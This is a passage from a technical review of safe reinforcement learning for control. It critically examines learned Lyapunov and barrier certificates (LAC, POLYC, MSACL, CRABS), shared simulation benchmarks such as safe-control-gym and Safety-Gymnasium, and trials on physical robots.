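The method allows random dynamics. Each state has a cost c(x), such as the expected distance from the goal after the next step. The system is stable in mean cost if the expected cost tends to zero from every starting state with c(x) ≤ b. The theorem requires positive constants with α₁c(x) ≤ v(x) ≤ α₂c(x) and

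E[v(x′) − v(x)] ≤ −α₃E[c(x)].

The expectations cover the states the system visits over infinitely long runs. The decrease condition at every state is therefore replaced by a single average, which a learner can estimate from samples.

The average change in v can be negative even if v rises at some states. If v falls by 1 at nine sampled states and rises by 5 at the tenth, the average change is −0.4. The 2017 grid test would reject the tenth state.

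The theorem also assumes that the system can start in any state in the region and that the closed loop is ergodic, meaning it settles into the same long-run distribution wherever it starts. Ergodicity rules out the earlier system x′ = 1.2x + u with limited force, which returns to the goal from 1.5 but escapes from 2.5. The 2017 method is designed to find the boundary between such states, which LAC's theorem assumes does not exist.

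The Lyapunov function also contributes very little to the theorem. The proof equates the sampling distribution with the long-run distribution, which by definition stays the same after one more step. The average of v is then equal before and after the step, so the left side of the inequality is zero for any v with a finite average. The condition can therefore hold only if the long-run average cost is already zero, which is what the theorem is supposed to establish.

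### LAC in practice

The critic's output is a sum of squares, so v is never negative, but unlike the design of Richards and colleagues, it can be zero away from the goal. The critic learns to predict either the discounted total cost or the cost over the next N steps. The policy update then penalizes

v(x′) − v(x) + α₃c(x),

averaged over recorded transitions, with a weight that grows while this average is positive. Training stops when the sampled condition holds.

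Han and colleagues (2020) tested LAC in simulation on a cart-pole, several robots and two gene regulatory networks, where the controller had to make a protein's concentration follow a reference signal. LAC converged in all ten training runs on every task. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that encourages varied actions, performed about as well on the cart-pole, the cheetah, the robot arm and the swimmer. SAC was less reliable on the gene networks and found worse policies for a four-legged robot.

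The robustness tests are better evidence for the stability term. After training, Han and colleagues changed the pole's length and the parameters of a gene network. LAC's policies still worked, while SAC's failed in every changed environment, even though the comparison included only SAC policies that had converged. LAC also withstood disturbances on the cart-pole better than an LQR. In another cart-pole test, policies became less robust to a sudden push as N increased. They were least robust when the critic was the full value function, which Berkenkamp and colleagues used as their certificate.

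### A bound for finite data

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, acknowledge that the earlier theorem needs infinite data. Their new theorem is meant to give a probability of stability from M independent runs of T steps each. It caps the cost at c̄ and adds an assumption about how quickly the state distribution settles, expressed by a number γ between 0 and 1. The data must then satisfy two requirements:

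- The average of v(x′) − v(x) + α₃c(x) over all samples is at most −ε.
- T is at least (b/ε)^(1/(1−γ)), where b = (α₂ + α₃)c̄.

These requirements contradict each other. Within a run, the changes in v add up to its last value minus its first. Since v lies between 0 and α₂c̄, the average change over T steps cannot be below −α₂c̄/T, so ε is at most α₂c̄/T. Therefore b/ε is at least (1 + α₃/α₂)T, which is more than T. Meeting the second requirement would take a run longer than T steps, whatever T is, so the probability bound never applies.

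With the published settings (c̄ = 1,000, α₃ = 0.005, ε = 0.0001 and α₂ of at least 0.01), the theorem requires more than 150,000 steps per run, but the training runs had 250. Longer runs wouldn't help, because they also reduce the largest possible ε.

The learned controller may still work well. In the only test, a simulated cart-pole, it brought the cart and the pole to rest from the tested starting states. A standard learner without the Lyapunov term left the cart away from its target and the pole swinging.

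### The empirical Lyapunov risk

LAC's critic depends on the task cost, so it suits only tasks where a low cost means being close to a goal. Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, train a critic that never uses the reward. Their method, POLYC, minimizes the empirical Lyapunov risk over N sampled states:

R = (1/N) Σᵢ [max(0, −v(xᵢ)) + max(0, v̇(xᵢ))] + v(0)².

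The first term penalizes negative values of v, the second penalizes states where v rises, and the last pushes v towards zero at the goal. For example, a sample with v = 2 and a rate of −1 adds nothing to the sum, while a sample with v = −0.5 and a rate of 0.3 adds 0.8. If these are the only samples and v(0) = 0.1, the risk is 0.8/2 + 0.1² = 0.41.

A true Lyapunov function has zero risk on any sample, but so do some functions that are not Lyapunov functions, such as v = 0, which carries no information about stability.

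Without the dynamics, the learner estimates the rate from two consecutive states:

v̇(x) ≈ (v(x′) − v(x))/Δt.

The estimate (v(t + Δt) − v(t))/Δt approaches the true rate of change of v as Δt shrinks, but it can have the wrong sign when Δt is large. Suppose v = x² and the system moves from x = 0.1 towards the goal at x = 0 with speed 1. The true rate is −0.2. After 0.25 seconds the system has overshot to x = −0.15, and the estimate is (0.0225 − 0.01)/0.25 = +0.05. Very short steps amplify measurement errors. If each value of v can be wrong by 0.001, a step of 0.01 seconds can distort the estimated rate by up to 0.2.

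The policy learns from a weighted sum of two signals. One is the ordinary advantage A, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. The other is a penalty for raising v:

(1 − β)A + β·min(0, −v̇).

With β = 0.5, an action with an advantage of 1 that raises v at a rate of 3 scores 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the learner avoids it. An action that lowers v gets no bonus. In *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Westenbroek, Castañeda and Agrawal (2022) instead add a Lyapunov term to the cost function. They also tested this design on a four-legged robot.

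### Tolerating small violations

Sampling can't prove that a learned critic satisfies the decrease condition everywhere. Chang and Gao therefore rely on an existing theorem about almost-Lyapunov functions, which may increase in small pockets of the state space. If each connected pocket is small enough, the function decreases more outside the pockets than it increases inside them. Trajectories that start in a slightly smaller level set then stay in the region and approach a small neighbourhood of the goal.

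Applying this theorem involves some of the same requirements as the method of Berkenkamp et al. (2017). Chang and Gao propose testing v on a grid whose spacing depends on the Lipschitz constant of its rate of change, which the learner would have to know. They also need to know how small the pockets must be, but they report no such size for their systems. Their drone has twelve state variables, so even ten grid cells per axis would mean 10¹² cells. They say the conditions were validated inside a level set for this drone, but they don't report how many states they tested.

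The control results are more convincing than the certificates. On the drone task, POLYC learned to follow a path, while LAC failed. On a car task, every method learned to follow the training path, but POLYC's controller also generalized well to a new one. In two walking tasks, where the goal is speed, POLYC kept better posture than SAC and PPO and learned at least as fast.

In the pendulum test, LAC's critic had more violations near the goal than POLYC's, yet LAC's controller stabilized the pendulum in every sampled run. A quadratic function from LQR failed the almost-Lyapunov test for POLYC's controller, but POLYC's learned critic passed. A failure may therefore be due to a poor candidate function rather than an unstable controller.

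### Learning from longer sequences

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, argue that single transitions contain too little information to train an accurate certificate. Their method stores sequences of n consecutive transitions and aims for exponential stability, where the distance to the goal shrinks at least as fast as a fixed exponential. The certificate should satisfy

α₁|x|² ≤ v(x) ≤ α₂|x|² and v(x′) ≤ (1 − α₃)v(x).

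Applying the decrease condition k times gives a limit on the distance after k steps:

|xₖ| ≤ √(α₂/α₁)·(1 − α₃)^(k/2)·|x₀|.

With the paper's values of 1, 2 and 0.15, a system that starts at distance 1 from the goal must be within 0.63 of it after ten steps. MSACL labels each later state in a sequence +1 if it meets the limit and −1 if it doesn't. A +1 means only that a function within the two quadratic bounds could have decreased fast enough between the first state and that one, whereas a −1 rules this out.

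The loss for each pair of states is

max(0, label·(v(xₖ) − (1 − α₃)ᵏv(x₀))).

The loss trains v to satisfy the required decrease when the label is positive and to violate it when the label is negative, so that the certificate does not classify a failed run as a success. A weighted average combines the losses for different k, with more weight on shorter intervals. Separate penalties push v towards the two quadratic bounds.

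The policy update is SAC's plus a stability advantage, (1 − α₃)ᵏv(x₀) − v(xₖ), averaged in the same way. The advantage is positive when v falls faster than required, so unlike POLYC's penalty, it also rewards actions that speed up convergence.

MSACL can reuse data from old policies. It gives less weight to sequences that have become less likely under the current policy, but reweighting cannot add information about states that the old policies never visited.

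### Six simulated tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and tested the run with the highest reward from 100 fixed starting states. The table shows how often the system came within 0.01 of its target.

| Task | MSACL | LAC | POLYC | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | 98% | 78% | 69% | 74% | 0% |
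| Ducted fan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 94% |
| Two-link arm | 100% | 100% | 60% | 67% | 48% |
| Car following a path | 99% | 17% | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Drone following a path | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The drone result is the most striking, but MSACL did not consistently stay near the target after reaching it. It first came within 0.01 of the target after about 50 steps on average, then was within that distance for only about 620 of the remaining 950 steps.

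The comparison also favours MSACL in some respects. MSACL's reward includes a bonus for coming very close to the target, which LAC's cost lacks. Choosing the best of five runs doesn't show how often training fails. The sequence length probably also varied between tasks, because the main results for the ducted fan and the car exactly match the separate ten-step results. With 20 steps, the default that Zhang and colleagues recommend, MSACL's success rate on the ducted fan fell to 95%, below those of LAC and POLYC.

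Longer training sequences helped on the hardest tasks. The drone never came within 0.2 of its path when trained on single steps, and it came within 0.01 only with sequences of 15 or 20 steps. On the two-link arm, the success rate rose from 60% with single steps to 100% with sequences of 20.

The learned policies also generalized to some new conditions. A car trained only on straight lines followed circles and sine curves with a position error below 0.1. A drone trained on a horizontal helix followed a vertical one with an error of about 0.02. Performance dropped under extreme disturbances or far from the training conditions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neural certificates lack strict formal guarantees and that MSACL does not prove stability.

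### Learning a barrier without violations

LAC, POLYC and MSACL do not keep the system safe while it learns. CRABS, the method Luo and Ma present in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), aims for zero safety violations during training. They point out that a learner cannot avoid violations if observing them is its only way to learn what is unsafe. CRABS instead learns a model from safe data and uses it to predict danger.

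The designer must describe the unsafe states and supply a safe initial policy, which may earn almost no reward. The method assumes deterministic dynamics, but needs no equations and no earlier data. Like the 2017 method, it assumes that the learned model's error bars are calibrated.

The barrier function is

h(x) = 1 − softplus(F(x) − F(x₀)) − B(x),

where F is a neural network, x₀ is the starting state and softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). The designer constructs B to be close to 0 at typical safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. Since softplus is always positive, h is negative at every unsafe state. At the start, h is about 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. The starting state is therefore inside the barrier and the unsafe states outside it, whatever the network learns.

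Training only has to make sure that the policy never leaves the set h ≥ 0. CRABS repeats four steps:

1. It collects data with random variations of the current policy. If every sampled action might lead outside the certified set, the certified policy acts instead.
2. It updates the model with the new data.
3. It searches the set for states from which a next state within the error bars has h < 0, and trains the barrier to remove these violations.
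4. It improves the policy's reward while keeping it certified.

This is the same basic cycle as in the 2017 method, but neural networks replace the Gaussian process and a search replaces the grid. The search moves candidate states at random, favoring larger violations. It can miss a violation, and the networks' predictions may not be calibrated. Luo and Ma therefore say they do not aim for an end-to-end formal guarantee.

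CRABS was tested on simulated tasks with two to four state variables. Several of the tasks reward states close to the safety limit. In one, the learner has to swing a rod as far as possible without reaching 90 degrees. CRABS had no violations during training, while earlier methods had hundreds of violations before they earned decent rewards. Even on a simple pendulum with two state variables, those methods had at least 80 unsafe runs. This is strong evidence that learning from a model can avoid violations that trial and error cannot, but only for small systems and with a safe policy to start from.

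### What a clean sample test proves

If a finished certificate passes at 10,000 new, independent states, the probability p of a violation at a state sampled the same way is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This is because the chance of seeing no violations in 10,000 samples, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, is about 5% when p is 0.03%.

If the state at each step of a 1,000-step run has the same distribution as the test states, the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, 1,000 × 0.0003 = 30%. This union bound holds even if the steps depend on each other. Reducing the bound to 1% would require about 300,000 clean test states.

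The test states must be independent. Ten runs of 1,000 steps produce 10,000 states, but neighbouring states within a run are similar. If only the runs are independent, ten runs without a violation are still compatible with violations in about 26% of runs.

Testing complete runs avoids the assumption about the distribution at each step. If about 300 runs of 1,000 steps contain no violations, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such runs contain a violation. This again takes about 300,000 states, and the conclusion applies only to runs of that length with the same policy and the same distribution of starting states.

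### Why a new policy needs a new test

Every policy update changes the closed loop, so the test results for the old policy no longer apply. For example, the policy u = −0.4x turns x′ = 1.2x + u into x′ = 0.8x, and v = x² decreases at all 10,000 test states except the goal. If the next update changes the policy to u = −0.1x, the loop becomes x′ = 1.1x and v increases at all of those states.

A new policy also visits different states. Suppose 0.03% of the states the old policy visits violate the condition, and the new policy visits such states 100 times as often. The violation probability per step then rises to 3%, even if the new policy takes the same actions there. Kushwaha and Biron say the main open problem for Lyapunov methods is whether certificates remain valid under such distribution shifts and under neural network errors.

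A certificate learned from samples needs fresh data from each new policy, and collecting that data means running the policy before anyone knows whether it is safe. The guarantee in Berkenkamp et al. (2017) avoids this problem because its error bars hold for every policy the algorithm tries.

### The case for learning from samples

Han and colleagues argue that the 2017 method is limited to simple, low-dimensional systems because it needs a grid. POLYC and MSACL both learned to control drones in simulation without a formula for the dynamics, whereas the 2017 grid test is impractical for a drone. The learned certificates also seem to improve convergence and robustness, particularly on tasks where ordinary learners fail.

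In return, the designer loses the certified region. With LAC, POLYC and MSACL, the designer also loses safety during learning. A known stabilizing policy can restore part of the guarantee. In *A framework for online, stabilizing reinforcement learning* (2022), such a policy takes over whenever the critic's update fails to produce the required decrease. This ensures a form of stability during learning, but again requires a policy that already stabilizes the system.

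Zhang and colleagues plan to combine MSACL with formal verification, but verification would require the equations or error bounds that MSACL was designed to work without.

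## Comparisons on simulated robots

The papers that introduced LAC, POLYC and MSACL chose the tasks, competing methods and settings for their own tests, as did the papers that introduced most other methods, including PS2-RL in 2026. A shared benchmark limits this choice by testing every method on the same simulated robot with the same measure of success. Several research groups published such benchmarks between 2021 and 2023, too early to include MSACL or PS2-RL.

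### One simulator for controllers and learners

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets control methods and reinforcement learning algorithms run on the same tasks. Each task is built as a reinforcement learning environment, a program that takes an action and returns the next state and a reward. The environments also supply the equations of motion that control engineers usually start from.

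The suite simulates three unstable systems. The cart and pole has four state variables. A drone that moves only up and down has two, and a planar drone, which can also move sideways and tilt, has six. Each system must either hold a position or follow a path. The cost is a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target state and action, and the learner's reward is the negative of this cost.

A controller can read the dynamics, the cost and the constraints as symbolic formulas, which it can differentiate or pass to an optimizer. A separate physics engine moves the robot, so the formulas may not match the simulated robot's behavior. The experimenter can change the robot's masses or the pole's length, add noise or sudden jumps to the actions and measurements, or push the robot with an outside force such as wind. Constraints have the form c(x, u) ≤ 0, and the environment returns their values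 at every step. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that these features make the suite more suitable than the older benchmark Safety Gym for research on transfer to real robots.

### Performance and data use

Yuan and colleagues compared an LQR, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO and SAC) and GP-MPC, a predictive controller that uses a Gaussian process to learn its model's error. In the cart-pole test, they gave GP-MPC a model with badly overestimated parameters. The cart and pole's motion under GP-MPC closely matched their motion under an LQR with the correct parameters. PPO and SAC also stabilized the pole, but their trajectories were quite different.

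The planar drone was harder. The LQR made fairly large tracking errors because its linear model is inaccurate for fast manoeuvres. PPO and SAC followed the path with slow oscillations, possibly because they learn from random actions and do not plan ahead.

The methods differed most in how much data they needed. Even before training, GP-MPC had an error that PPO and SAC matched only after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It then reached its best performance with at most a tenth of their data. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to its reasonable prior model, so the result reflects the value of that model as much as the quality of the learning method.

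With enough data, PPO and SAC performed about as well as GP-MPC on the cart and pole, and PPO also did so on the drone. The suite runs 10 to 20 times faster than real time, so 1,000 seconds of experience take less than two minutes to simulate. Collecting the same experience on a physical drone would mean flying it with poor policies for about a quarter of an hour.

### Violations and robustness

Yuan and colleagues measured safety on the cart and pole as the share of time the system spent outside its limits. They added a barrier-function filter that learns its model error, and a version of PPO with a safety layer. The safety layer is a pretrained network that predicts how an action will change the constraints. It moves an unsafe action to the nearest one it predicts to be safe.

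GP-MPC and the barrier filter needed far fewer training examples than PPO with the safety layer to reduce violations. After training, all three had similar violation rates. Plain PPO also improved, but not to the level of GP-MPC or the barrier filter.

In another test, the drone's target path left the permitted region, as in the PS2-RL tasks. GP-MPC kept the drone within the limits and followed the path as closely as they allowed. PPO with the safety layer did not balance these two requirements as well.

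The robustness tests changed the pole's length or added noise to the force on the cart. A wrong pole length affected the LQR and GP-MPC less than the model-free learners. Training PPO on poles of random length made it more robust. Another learner, trained against simulated opponents that disturbed the force, handled noisy forces well but performed less well with a wrong pole length.

These comparisons demonstrate the suite and do not rank the methods. Yuan and colleagues warn that comparisons depend on careful parameter tuning, and they did not try to find the best settings for every method.

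### Three demonstrations from the robotics review

The same seven researchers wrote the review by Brunke and colleagues, which includes experiments with the same suite. They state that these results do not establish that any approach is superior.

| Method | Task | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-MPC | Hold the planar drone in place within limits | 80 seconds | Stayed within the limits, while linear predictive control without learning quickly broke one |
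| PPO with a safety layer | Balance the pole with limits on the cart's position | Over 9 hours | Fewer violations than plain PPO or PPO with a penalty |
| Predictive safety filter on a poorly trained PPO policy | Balance the pole within limits | Not part of the comparison | Stayed within the limits, while the policy alone broke them |

In the drone test, both controllers started with a model that overestimated the drone's mass by 50%. The linear controller's model predicted a gentle climb at full thrust, but the simulated drone was lighter and overshot the limit. GP-MPC learned the model error and kept a margin proportional to its 95% confidence interval. Like the fixed β of 2 in the 2017 experiment, this margin lacks joint coverage.

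Nine hours is more than 400 times as long as GP-MPC's 80 seconds of data, but this ratio does not measure how much more efficient GP-MPC is, because the robots and tasks differ and only GP-MPC had a prior model. Brunke and colleagues also selected the 80 seconds from a couple of minutes of recordings.

In Brunke and colleagues' comparison, which used ten random seeds, the safety layer reduced violations without slowing PPO's progress towards a low cost. However, it needed careful tuning, especially of the setting that determines how strongly it reacts near a limit.

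### Replacing, projecting or masking unsafe actions

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways to prevent unsafe actions. Action replacement substitutes a safe action, either chosen at random or taken from a fail-safe controller. Action projection uses the safe action nearest to the proposed one, as the barrier filters do. Action masking lets the learner choose only among safe actions.

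For example, in the system x′ = 1.2x + u, with forces u between −0.4 and 0.4, keeping |x| ≤ 2 from x = 1.9 requires a force between −0.4 and −0.28. If the learner proposes 0.1, projection returns −0.28, which takes the system to x = 2, where −0.4 is the only safe force. Random replacement uses −0.34 on average, which leads to x = 1.94, where the range of safe forces is slightly wider. Masking would restrict the learner's output to the safe range, such as by rescaling it.

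Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on a pendulum and a planar drone with six state variables. They computed one control-invariant set per task in advance and used it for every method. They counted an action as safe only if every next state possible under the bounded disturbances was in this set. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of how each method responds to an unsafe action, but it assumes that a good safe set is available.

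They combined the responses with five learning algorithms and trained each combination with ten random seeds. No protected learner left the safe set, as the theory predicts when the model and its disturbance bounds are correct, which they were in the simulator.

The table gives the results of trained drone policies for three of the algorithms over 30 test episodes. The first number is the average return, where values closer to zero are better. The percentage is the intervention rate, the share of steps in which the protection changed the action.

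| Response to an unsafe action | TD3 | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random safe replacement | −0.19, 12% | −0.39, 23% | −0.13, 2% |
| Fail-safe replacement | −0.26, 5% | −0.27, 27% | −0.34, 41% |
| Projection | −0.25, 26% | −0.31, 47% | −0.34, 46% |
| Masking | −0.16 | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| No protection | −0.90 | −0.86 | −0.11 |

The table omits intervention rates for masking because they are not comparable with the others. Krasowski and colleagues calculate them from the size of the safe action set.

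Across all five algorithms, random replacement achieved a higher average reward than projection or masking and intervened less often on average. With SAC, for example, it changed 5% of actions, while projection changed 52%. But the ranking depends on the algorithm, as masking was the best method for TD3 and the worst for PPO with continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues, who proposed this continuous form of masking, report that its results on the drone were mixed.

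They attribute projection's weakness to the effect in the example above. Projection moves actions to the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions for the next step. Small numerical errors also made some of their projection problems unsolvable. They therefore recommend projection mainly to designers who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

Without protection, TD3 and continuous PPO had violation rates of 0.95 and 0.94 in the test episodes. Unprotected discrete PPO had no violations and a better return than any protected version in the table. But unprotected learners violated the limits during training, so discrete PPO's final test result would not justify training the policy on a physical drone.

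When a filter intervenes, the machine executes a different action from the one the learner proposed. The comparison also tested a possible remedy, which is to record the executed action in the training data. For discrete PPO with random replacement, this lowered the return from −0.13 to −0.42 and raised the intervention rate from 2% to 82%. PPO assumes that its data come from its current policy, and the replacement actions do not. TD3 can learn from other policies' actions, and its return hardly changed.

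A constant penalty for each intervention worked better. With fail-safe replacement, it improved discrete PPO's return from −0.34 to −0.19 and cut interventions from 41% to 1%. Krasowski and colleagues caution that other tasks may need more careful tuning, or that learners may exploit the penalty.

### What Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium measure

OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, became one of the most popular public benchmarks in the field, according to *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022). Its simulated robots, including a wheeled car and a four-legged walker, travel to goals, push boxes or press buttons. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added camera input and more robots and tasks, including some for several agents.

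A robot in these environments incurs a cost when it enters a marked hazard, hits a pillar or disturbs a fragile vase. Other tasks reward fast running but add a cost for excessive speed. The tasks are constrained Markov decision processes with a limit on the cost of an episode. Ji and colleagues set this limit to 25 in their comparison of code libraries.

The table shows some of their results. Each cell gives the reward as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's reward, then the cost as a multiple of the limit. PPO-Lag is PPO with the Lagrangian method, and CPO is constrained policy optimization.

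| Task | PPO | PPO-Lag | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 1.00, 1.93 | 0.47, 1.50 | 0.78, 1.10 |
| Car, press buttons | 1.00, 16.09 | 0.01, 0.47 | 0.08, 1.75 |
| Four-legged robot, reach goals | 1.00, 2.28 | 0.05, 0.00 | 0.30, 0.50 |
| Ant, run within a speed limit | 1.00, 38.33 | 0.54, 0.22 | 0.52, 0.56 |

On the six speed tasks, PPO-Lag reduced the average cost by 98% and the reward by 45%. The 20 navigation tasks were harder because their layouts are more random. PPO-Lag exceeded the cost limit on six of them and CPO on twelve. PPO-Lag's cost also fluctuated more during training, which agrees with the Lagrangian results of Chow and colleagues.

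A method can meet the cost limit on average and still exceed it on individual tasks. TRPO-Lag, another Lagrangian method, had an average cost just below the limit across the speed tasks, but its cost on the humanoid robot was 2.38 times the limit.

### Why a low cost says little about stability

A stability certificate describes whether a system returns to a goal state, while a cost counts unwanted events along the way. Suppose a system starts at x = 1 and each step that lands between 0.45 and 0.7 adds 1 to the cost. The stable loop x′ = 0.8x passes through 0.64 and 0.512, so its cost is 2. The unstable loop x′ = 1.2x moves away from both the hazard and the goal, so its cost is 0.

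In the goal tasks, the target also moves whenever the robot reaches it, so the robot has no fixed state to converge to. A robot can even have zero cost while doing almost nothing useful. With PPO-Lag, for example, the four-legged robot had zero cost but earned only 5% of PPO's reward.

The cost limit is also a weak guarantee of safety, because it applies only to the expected total cost. With a limit of 25 and a cost of 1 per step in a hazard, a robot can enter hazards in every episode and still stay within the limit.

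None of the nine single-agent algorithms in the main comparison by Ji and colleagues uses a Lyapunov or barrier function. Their results therefore cover only alternatives to such certificates, including the Lagrangian methods that Chow and colleagues wanted to improve on.

### The shift to model-free methods

Safety Gym doesn't give learners the equations of motion, so it suits model-free methods. In their survey, Kushwaha and Biron found a shift towards such methods since 2017, which may help explain Safety Gym's popularity. They also found that methods combining Lyapunov and barrier functions have been the most active area since 2022.

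These findings come from a literature search they call "narrative, semi-systematic", not a complete count of papers. Their criteria exclude predictive control without reinforcement learning and certificates learned separately from any policy. Much of that work relies on models, so excluding it may exaggerate the shift. Their table of Lyapunov methods still includes a model-based one from 2025.

The experiments in the same table have little in common. They cover pendulums, grid worlds, a power plant, road traffic, fluid flow, an electricity microgrid and vehicle parking. Returns from different tasks cannot be compared, even if the methods all use a Lyapunov function.

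### The missing 2017 baseline

The experiments by Yuan, Brunke, Krasowski, Ji and their colleagues do not include the 2017 algorithm. Angela Schoellig helped develop both that algorithm and safe-control-gym, but the suite uses GP-MPC as its baseline for learning with a Gaussian process. Krasowski and colleagues cite the 2017 method as an approach with probabilistic guarantees, but their benchmark covers only methods with hard guarantees.

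These benchmarks therefore cannot show whether the 2017 method performs better or worse than its successors. A later method's advantage over PPO or an LQR does not show that it outperforms the 2017 method, because none of these studies tested the 2017 method against the same baselines. The pendulum experiment by Berkenkamp and colleagues is evidence that their algorithm works, but it does not provide a score on a shared task.

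Kushwaha and Biron describe the 2025 model-based method as similar to the 2017 approach, with a Lyapunov term added to its reward. This successor was tested on a new task, a custom simulation of a surface vessel, so its results do not provide the missing comparison.

The size of the grid limits which robots a rerun could cover. With τ = 0.01 and each state variable scaled to run from −1 to 1, the planar drone would need about 4.7 × 10¹⁶ grid points. At a million points per second, one check would take roughly 1,500 years. The drone that moves only up and down would need 40,000 points, but its dynamics are linear, so standard methods already work well on it.

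The pendulum used by Krasowski and colleagues is a better candidate because it is nonlinear and has only two state variables. However, its motor can exert about three times the maximum torque from gravity, so the test would need a weaker motor for the region of attraction to matter. Anyone running the comparison would also have to choose between the practical β of 2 and a larger value that preserves the guarantee.

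### What makes scores incomparable

GP-MPC has access to a model, so its low data use does not account for the work of deriving the model's equations. A designer who already has the equations can skip this work, but for a robot with complicated contacts or soft parts, finding them may be harder than collecting more data.

A safe starting policy has a similar effect. CRABS begins with one, while a standard learner usually begins with random actions and must discover the limits by violating them. A fair comparison would give both learners the same initial policy, or at least count the violations that occurred in developing it. ActSafe's neural version does not count violations during its warm-up.

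The rules for counting violations also affect the results. Suppose a cart crosses its limit at step 10 of a 250-step episode and stays outside. In the cart-pole test by Brunke and colleagues, the episode would end immediately with one violation. If the episode continued, the cart would violate the limit in 241 steps, or 96% of the time. The run is unsafe under either rule. A count taken only after training could miss the violation, as the unprotected discrete PPO policy shows.

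Some methods depend heavily on a penalty the experimenter chooses. In the PS2-RL drone test, raising the penalty for violations more than doubled the share of safe episodes. A researcher who tunes the new method but leaves its competitors at their default settings can therefore produce a large difference that has little to do with the methods themselves.

Reinforcement learning results vary between training runs with different random seeds. If training fails in 30% of runs, the chance that every run succeeds is about 34% with three runs and about 3% with ten. Krasowski and colleagues used ten seeds, whereas Ji and colleagues describe their comparison of code libraries as "over 3 seeds".

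The same algorithm can perform very differently depending on its implementation. Ji and colleagues compared their version of CPO with versions from two other libraries. On the humanoid speed task, CPO earned 0.71 of PPO's reward in their library and 0.05 and 0.36 in the other two, all within the cost limit. On the car's button task, the original code for FOCOPS, another constrained learner, earned far more reward than their version, but its cost was six times the limit, compared with 1.2 times for theirs.

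The scale of the reward can also be misleading. On a task where a point robot pushes a box, a constrained learner scored 5.30, more than five times PPO's reward. PPO was unconstrained and should have been able to do at least as well, so the high score mainly reflects how poorly PPO learned the task.

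## Trials on physical robots

Simulated robots follow the simulator's equations, so benchmarks can't show how real delays, sensor errors and hard contacts affect a learned controller. None of the trials below used the algorithm from Berkenkamp et al. (2017). They differ mainly in how much of the learning took place on the robot.

| Robot | What was known beforehand | Where it learned | Comparison on the robot |
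|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot quadrotor | A safe pair of controller gains | On the machine, 2.5 minutes | The starting gains |
| Quanser cart and pole | A simulator | About five hours in simulation, then 20 seconds on the machine | The simulation-trained policy |
| A1 quadruped | A linearized body model and a working controller | On the machine, 5 minutes, or 1 minute with a load | The existing controller |
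| G1 humanoid | A simulator and a simple barrier model | In simulation | A policy without barrier terms |
| Quadrotor among obstacles | A simulator | In simulation | A baseline controller |

### Tuning two gains on a quadrotor

Three of the four authors of the 2017 method had tested safe learning on a real drone two years earlier. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the position controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. This controller computes the desired pitch angle as

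u = k₁(x − r) + k₂ẋ,

where x is the position along one axis, ẋ the speed and r the target position. Learning changed only the gains k₁ and k₂. Separate controllers handled the other directions and the heading.

The algorithm, a version of SafeOpt, uses a Gaussian process to predict a performance score for every pair of gains. Each measurement of a score is a five-second flight in which the drone has to move one metre. A pair counts as safe if the lower end of the error bar on its predicted score is above a threshold. The algorithm looks for safe pairs that might be the best, or whose result might make other pairs count as safe. Of these, it tests the one with the widest error bar.

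Like SafeOpt, the 2017 method picks the most uncertain safe experiment. But SafeOpt's Gaussian process models a score instead of the dynamics, and SafeOpt has no Lyapunov function or certified region of states. It relies on unstable controllers typically scoring badly over a long enough flight. Five seconds may be too short for some of them. An oscillation that grows by 5% per second is only 28% larger after five seconds, but reaches almost 19 times its original size after a minute.

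The threshold has to be slightly below the starting gains' score, or the algorithm could not classify any neighbouring gains as safe. The printed formula instead requires a cost 5% lower than the starting cost. The starting gains themselves would fail this test, so the formula is probably a misprint.

None of the 30 test flights fell below the threshold, and the final gains gave a much faster and smoother response than the initial ones. Berkenkamp and colleagues deliberately included positive gains in the search range that would certainly have crashed the drone. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which has no safety condition, would have started with the unstable pair (0.1, 0.1). They infer this from its selection rule and report no comparison flights.

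The drone experiment didn't require a model of the drone. The drone's unknown delays and proprietary on-board controller affected the measured scores directly, so nobody had to bound their effect. The experiment did require an assumption about how quickly the score changes with the gains. Under the kernel used, two scores have a correlation of 0.48 if one gain differs by 0.05 and 0.14 if it differs by 0.1, so the safe set grows in small steps. β was 2, as in the 2017 experiment.

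The algorithm searched a grid of 10,000 gain pairs. The policy network in the 2017 pendulum experiment has 1,024 weights between its two hidden layers alone, far too many to search with such a grid. The flights are good evidence that a drone can safely tune a few parameters, but not that it can safely learn a neural network policy.

### A Lyapunov function in the cost

Westenbroek and colleagues also trained controllers on the robot itself, but they used neural networks and put no safety condition on exploration. They used a control Lyapunov function W, which some available action can lower at every state except the goal. Adding W to the cost function means the learner doesn't have to look as far ahead.

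With an ordinary cost, a learner that looks only a few steps ahead may not find a stabilizing policy. As with the 2017 value function, the discounted future cost falls only where the present cost is high enough. If the optimal future cost is at most C times the cost of the present state, the theory guarantees that the optimal policy is stabilizing for discount factors γ above 1 − 1/C. With C = 100, this guarantee requires γ above 0.99, and learning with such a high discount factor can require vast amounts of data.

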